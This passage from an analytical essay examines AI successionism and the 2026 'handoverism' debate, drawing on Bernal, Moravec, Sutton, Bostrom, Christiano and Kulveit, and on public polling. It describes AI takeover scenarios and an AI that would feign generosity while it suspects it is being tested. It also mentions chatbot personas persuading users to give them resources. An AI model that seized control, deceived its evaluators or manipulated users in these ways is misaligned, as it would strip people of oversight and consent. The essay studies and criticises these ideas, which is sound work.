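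That answer is conditional, and it assumes some way of telling which universe is best. Yet when Patel suggested giving AI good values, Sutton asked whether there were any universal values that everyone could agree on, and he called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way. There may be a best universe even if people disagree about it, but someone still has to say what makes it best. Sutton came closest to doing so in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), where he said that biological extinction was "not the point" because understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans".

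Faggella's argument centres on consciousness. He told the symposium that it would be a mistake to "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes", when AI might spread consciousness much further than people can and produce kinds of bliss and moral value they cannot imagine. By his standard, an AI that could outthink everyone but felt nothing would not be a worthy successor, even though it would satisfy Sutton's four steps.

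Faggella's standard also differs from Bernal's. Bernal denied that happiness was the purpose of life, while Faggella counts bliss among the things an AI could offer the universe. Bernal said only that the possible end of consciousness "may be an end or a beginning", whereas Faggella would take it to mean that the flame had gone out.

But his standard is hard to apply. Moravec thought a robot could behave as if it were conscious, and say that it was, without anyone being able to prove otherwise. If he was right, people might hand over the future without ever finding out whether their successor was worthy.

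### What happens to everyone else

Moravec planned a more comfortable decline for humanity than Bernal did. Fully automated companies would pay taxes, and governments would distribute the money as a lifetime income, so people could be retired from birth. Laws programmed into the machines would prevent the companies from cheating. When Platt objected that this looked unstable, Moravec agreed and said that getting those laws right would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

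According to Moravec's synopsis, "tame" machines would look after people in this retirement "for a while", and people should then "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He told Platt that this would no more be extinction than a new generation of children is extinction for the adults before it. But parents die whatever their children do, and the children carry on the species. Moravec also thought the machines might re-create past human beings in simulations, out of interest in their own origins. Bernal's human zoo depended on the same scientific curiosity.

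Moravec said the market would give people a choice, because they could decide whether to buy the robots. When asked about people who did not want this kind of progress, he answered, "they'll get used to it!" His answer repeats Bernal's argument from changing desires, but applies it to people who never agreed to the change.

Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". That is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because someone who refused a brain implant would still have to live in a world where more intelligent beings hold the power. Bernal's scheme has the same weakness. His first patients choose their operation, but he expected transformed men to take control of the medical profession soon afterwards. Untransformed people would then have little say in how the operation was used.

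The biologist at Faggella's symposium held the view closest to Bernal's idea of a divided humanity. He wanted AI to work out how best to merge with people and then direct its own evolution, and he expected only a select group to make it through. Vox's reporter suspected that this group would be the sort of people invited to such events.

Torres doubts that ordinary people would survive for long under either kind of successor. Some supporters of transformed humans hope ordinary people could live alongside them, but Torres argues that ordinary people would be of no use to their successors and would go on consuming resources the successors wanted. Bernal saw the same danger and thought it would ease if the altered humans left for space. Moravec forecasts that machines will go into space first, use up the materials and sunlight there, and then turn back to the Earth.

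## Why do critics want human values and human control preserved?

If Moravec's machines do turn back to the Earth, it matters what they want its materials for. Successionists tend to assume that greater minds will put the materials to better use. Critics reply that a mind can be very capable and still want nothing worthwhile, and they also object on grounds of loyalty, consent and motive. In the autumn of 2026, a separate dispute began over whether people should give up control to AI even if nobody dies.

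### Intelligence with nothing to show for it

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how a brilliant future could turn out to be worthless. He supposed that minds could run on computers and copy or edit themselves, so that the kinds that multiplied fastest would soon outnumber the rest. In one scenario, the minds save effort by handing mental tasks to efficient standard modules, until the modules do everything and nothing conscious remains. In another, they stay conscious but give up play, art and humour. Bostrom suggested that these pastimes may have lasted among humans partly because they advertised health and skill. Minds with more efficient ways of proving their quality would not need them, and those that worked all the time would outcompete the rest.

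Either world could satisfy Sutton's argument for succession, since the most capable things would hold power in both. Bernal's compound mind, with its specialised members and synthetic cells, looks vulnerable to the first scenario. His standard of daring and experiment does not rule that scenario out, since unconscious machines could explore and experiment for ever.

Bostrom did not think either outcome inevitable. He thought a single authority at the top, such as a world government, could restrain the competition that produces them. But Sutton's argument begins with the claim that no such authority exists. If he is right, its absence is a reason both to expect succession and to fear it.

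Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, thought that getting human values even slightly wrong might lose almost everything of value. In *Value is Fragile* (2009) he compared human values to a telephone number, since a caller who gets nine digits right out of ten does not reach someone nine-tenths like the right person. His main example was boredom. A powerful mind with every human value except a liking for novelty might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. The argument is strongest when applied to a mind that pursues its goals to the extreme. People value different things and still live well, so some differences must be harmless, but nobody has a reliable list of them. The argument also counts against the guest at Faggella's symposium who was content that AI had learned from human writing, because a system can inherit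 a great deal from humanity and still lack the part that mattered.

Successionists can reply that they never meant to welcome just any AI. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano allowed that an AI that did not share human aims might still be a good successor, one to which people could gladly leave the universe. He separated this from whether an AI deserves moral concern. An AI might be able to suffer, and so deserve decent treatment, but want things that would make it a terrible successor. He also distrusted the comparison of AIs with children. Companies are human creations too, and he found it just as realistic to imagine an automated corporation spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit.

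Christiano sketched a test based on reciprocity. People might let AIs develop in a simulated world, and trust them only if, with the positions reversed, they would make room for beings like humans. But an AI that suspected it was being tested would have good reason to be generous until the test ended.

The people who set the standard may also be mistaken. A writer for the research organisation Forethought is "very worried" about AIs "locking in the moral beliefs of 21st-century humans". If people hand over to AIs at all, the writer wants those AIs to do careful moral philosophy and act on what they find, even where it departs from present practice. This improves on Bernal's argument from changing desires, because the new values would come from reasoning rather than surgery. But someone still has to tell good moral reasoning from reasoning that is only persuasive. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics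 of AI Successionism*, warns that the two are easy to confuse, and notes that some chatbot personas already persuade people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights.

A standard of worth therefore makes the idea of a good successor defensible, but gives no reason to expect one. Kulveit complains that successionists often defend the claim that some succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the likely kind is good. Faggella mostly avoids this because he says what a successor would have to be like to be good. The criticism applies more to Sutton, who recommends a welcoming attitude before anyone knows what the successors will be like.

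### Taking humanity's side

Even a successor that met the standard might have no claim on human loyalty. Sigal Samuel, who reports for Vox, argued in May 2026 that value is always value to someone. If so, Sutton's talk of "the best universe that it could" be leaves out the essential question of whom the universe would be best for. On this view, people who decline to step aside for a successor are asking what would be good for themselves and those they love, not overlooking a fact about the cosmos.

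The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar loyalty to humanity in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined wiser, fair-minded aliens who come to run human affairs for the better. He said the question at that point would be which side one is on, and he thought people could resist the aliens without first proving them wrong.

The usual reply is that preferring humanity is speciesism, the charge Page made against Musk. Peter Singer popularized the word in the 1970s to describe discounting animals' suffering because they are not human. The charge is strong against cruelty, because pain is bad for any being that feels it, but weaker against people who merely refuse to give their future away. A mother can feed her own children first without implying that other children's hunger matters less, though it would be wrong for her to steal their food. Similarly, loyalty to humanity could justify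 not building a successor, but it could not justify tormenting a conscious one that already existed.

Samuel's premise undermines the idea of a universe that is best for nobody in particular, but Faggella wants a universe full of beings who enjoy it. A conscious AI would be someone too, and things could go well or badly for it. To answer Faggella, Samuel also needs to claim that people may give extra weight to their own kind.

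Samuel concedes that humanity has never been fixed, but this supports Bernal's case more than that of today's advocates of separately built AI. Bernal's transformed humans begin as somebody's children, live an ordinary life and remember it. If loyalty follows descent and shared memory, it could extend to them, at least through the early stages of their transformation. Extending it to a machine that was never anyone's child is much harder, unless Sutton is right that kinship is a matter of choice, and in that case people would also be free to reject machines as kin.

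### How humanity would make way

In 2025 Torres distinguished between going extinct and being extinct. Going extinct is the process, including who dies, how they die, and whether they had any say. Being extinct is the condition afterwards, when no human beings exist. If everyone freely decided to have no children and the last generation lived in comfort, the process might harm nobody, so a critic would have to object to the loss of humanity itself. If machines killed everyone, the process would be an atrocity even if the machines went on to build a splendid civilisation.

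Successionists mainly compare a universe run by humans with one run by something better, and say much less about how the first would give way to the second. Kulveit thinks this omission defeats their case. He says most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways of bringing succession about are force and trickery.

Moravec's proposal of a long, well-funded retirement for humanity is the gentlest answer successionists have. But even that would need everyone's agreement, and several billion people will not all agree. If a majority vote were enough, the majority could end the species against the wishes of people who wanted it to continue. Their objection is enough on its own to make the case against succession. Kulveit adds that people now alive have no right to decide for every generation that might have followed, but this is more debatable, because philosophers disagree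 about whether people who never exist can be wronged.

Torres doubts that ordinary people and their successors could share the world for long, because both would want the same resources. *The choice before us*, a chapter from an essay against building superintelligence, recounts the one precedent. Humans last shared the Earth with other talking, toolmaking minds in Europe about 40,000 years ago, and those other minds died out, "wholly or in part due to the efforts of ours".

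The Neanderthals are a single case, which cannot establish a rule, and they were not quite replaced. They interbred with the newcomers, and many people alive today carry some of their DNA. Nobody designed the newcomers' motives, whereas engineers might build AIs that wanted to leave room for people. Coexistence would then depend on getting those motives right and keeping them right for as long as the AIs were stronger. Torres has good reason to think coexistence would be precarious, but this does not show that it must fail.

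Bernal's human zoo is a useful test because its inhabitants avoid both outcomes that Torres distinguishes, going extinct and being extinct. They are healthy, comfortable and numerous enough to study. Yet something has gone badly wrong, because they never agreed to live as specimens and cannot refuse an arrangement they do not know about. Their contentment does not count as consent, since it is produced by the same management that keeps them ignorant.

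The zoo also lasts only as long as its keepers remain curious and have no better use for the Earth. So survival is too low a standard for judging the process. People also need to know what is happening to them and be able to stop it.

### Why the idea appeals

Kulveit asks why successionism spreads and sets aside whether it is true. He argues that people building AI are uncomfortable because they know the arguments that it could end in disaster, are helping to speed it up, and want to think of themselves as good. Sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of catastrophe and the wish to be on the winning side of history add to the strain. Ideas that relieve this strain tend to spread whether or not they are accurate. Successionism relieves it very well, because it lets a reckless engineer feel like the hero of a cosmic story. Kulveit admits that other comforting thoughts are more common, such as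 the belief that it is better for responsible people to build AI first.

None of this shows that successionism is false. A patient who longs to hear that a lump is harmless may be right, and the way to find out is to examine the lump. But an explanation like Kulveit's can weaken the evidence from expert opinion. If AI researchers would have taken to the idea whatever its merits, an outsider can learn very little from the fact that many clever researchers believe it, though their arguments still need answers.

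In the comments on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety, and said it was bad form to explain opponents' views by their psychology before answering their arguments. Another commenter relayed the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy believing in AI catastrophe because it makes them feel they know an important secret. A third wondered whether people might find near-certainty of doom a relief because they would not be to blame for failing.

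Kulveit replied that successionism is a special case because it does not help anyone predict events or solve practical problems, and close to no philosophers endorse the forms he had in mind. He thinks questions about ultimate value are so hard that people can find impressive reasons for almost any answer they already want. That warning is fair, though it also applies to his own side. But he also gives direct arguments against successionism in an appendix, and those about consent and irreversible loss are stronger than his psychological explanation.

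The diagnosis fits Bernal only in part. He was not building what he described, so he had no guilty conscience about it to soothe, and he admitted that the prospect repelled him. But he did believe in progress, and later in a theory of history that predicted which side would win. Those beliefs may have made his forecast easier for him to accept, but they do not show whether it was a good one.

### Giving up control without dying out

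People could survive, even flourish, and still lose control of their future. In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander defended one version of this in "Against Against Handover" (summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*). He distinguishes successionism, the view that AIs should rule even at the expense of human interests, from "handoverism", the view that people still put their own interests first but may serve them best by giving control to aligned AIs. He says almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism, and he finds handoverism plausible.

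*Handing over humanity*, by the science writer Teslo (2026), brought the idea to a wider audience on 11 November. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent machine to rule everyone. He did not want this, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he feared extinction more. Alexander's preferred version, as she reads him, is to build a godlike AI, make sure it is aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

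Teslo asks how anyone could be sure enough of the AI's benevolence, what democracy would mean after a handover, and when most of humanity would get to agree. Alexander's supporters have a serious reply to the last two questions. People already accept rule by institutions they barely influence, and a wise, kind ruler might give them better lives than elected politicians do. But people can vote politicians out and learn from bad choices. A lasting handover removes that protection in the case where Christiano's problem, how to test a successor, is hardest to solve. Bernal's government by scientific advisers had the same defect, even though the advisers were human.

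Two weeks later, on 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that many inside the AI company Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he had told the *New York Times* that where lives and safety are at stake, people would "really want to turn it over" to AI, and in a 2024 essay he had imagined an economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people. An old company slide described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills also noted that Amodei had spoken of "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if that meant worse decisions. A spokesperson told her that Anthropic trains its model Claude not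 to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to "surrender human free will". He said AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that Mills had confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios, which published her report, stood by it. Amodei pointed to essays and interviews in which he had argued for democratic oversight. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports, however, that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic, presumably the ones Mills had quoted.

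His distinction holds for most of those remarks. A society can let software drive its cars and still decide where the roads go. The distinction works less well for the economy he imagined, though he offered that as only one possibility, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. It could also weaken in practice if AIs come to do so many of the separate tasks that people keep the right to decide but no longer understand enough to use it.

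Readers disagreed about how to interpret Dario Amodei's denial that he supported AI handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with everything Amodei had said in public. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported handover, and thought other leaders at Anthropic had been more explicit.

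Rival executives had defended human control before Amodei's denial. Earlier in November, Sam Altman of OpenAI had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". In his reply to Mills, Amodei accused unnamed competitors of posturing while building the same products. Mowshowitz nearly agrees with him, arguing that no AI company has a stable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent machines. Apart from not building them, he knows of no alternative to handover that isn't worse. Boaz Barak of OpenAI has proposed an alternative in which trusted AIs monitor the others and keep them from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a cap on the pace of progress, which Barak does not know how to impose.

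Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thinks many in the industry have stopped looking for an alternative to AI running society. The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, reports a Harvard lecture in which he said they agree that AI will take over "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, denies that there is such a consensus.

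Nobody has measured how many people in the field favour handover. The figure in circulation is Teslo's estimate, based on conversations. Parekh reports that, by this estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds "some version" of the view, as does a larger share of people in core roles at those companies. The estimate includes people who are merely resigned to handover, but Williams repeats it as the share that "supports" handover.

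Evidence about the American public is firmer. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research of slightly more than 2,000 adults, chosen to be representative:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
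| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Other pollsters found similar unease about the pace of AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55 and 77 per cent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded the question differently.

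The Blue Rose questions in the table were about who should be in charge and whether AI should advance, not about being replaced by a worthy successor. The answers also come from one country, while a handover would affect every country. Majorities can misjudge their own interests, so a poll cannot show that a handover would be bad for people. The results are still a problem for a view that claims to put human interests first, and for Sutton, who wants the change to be voluntary.
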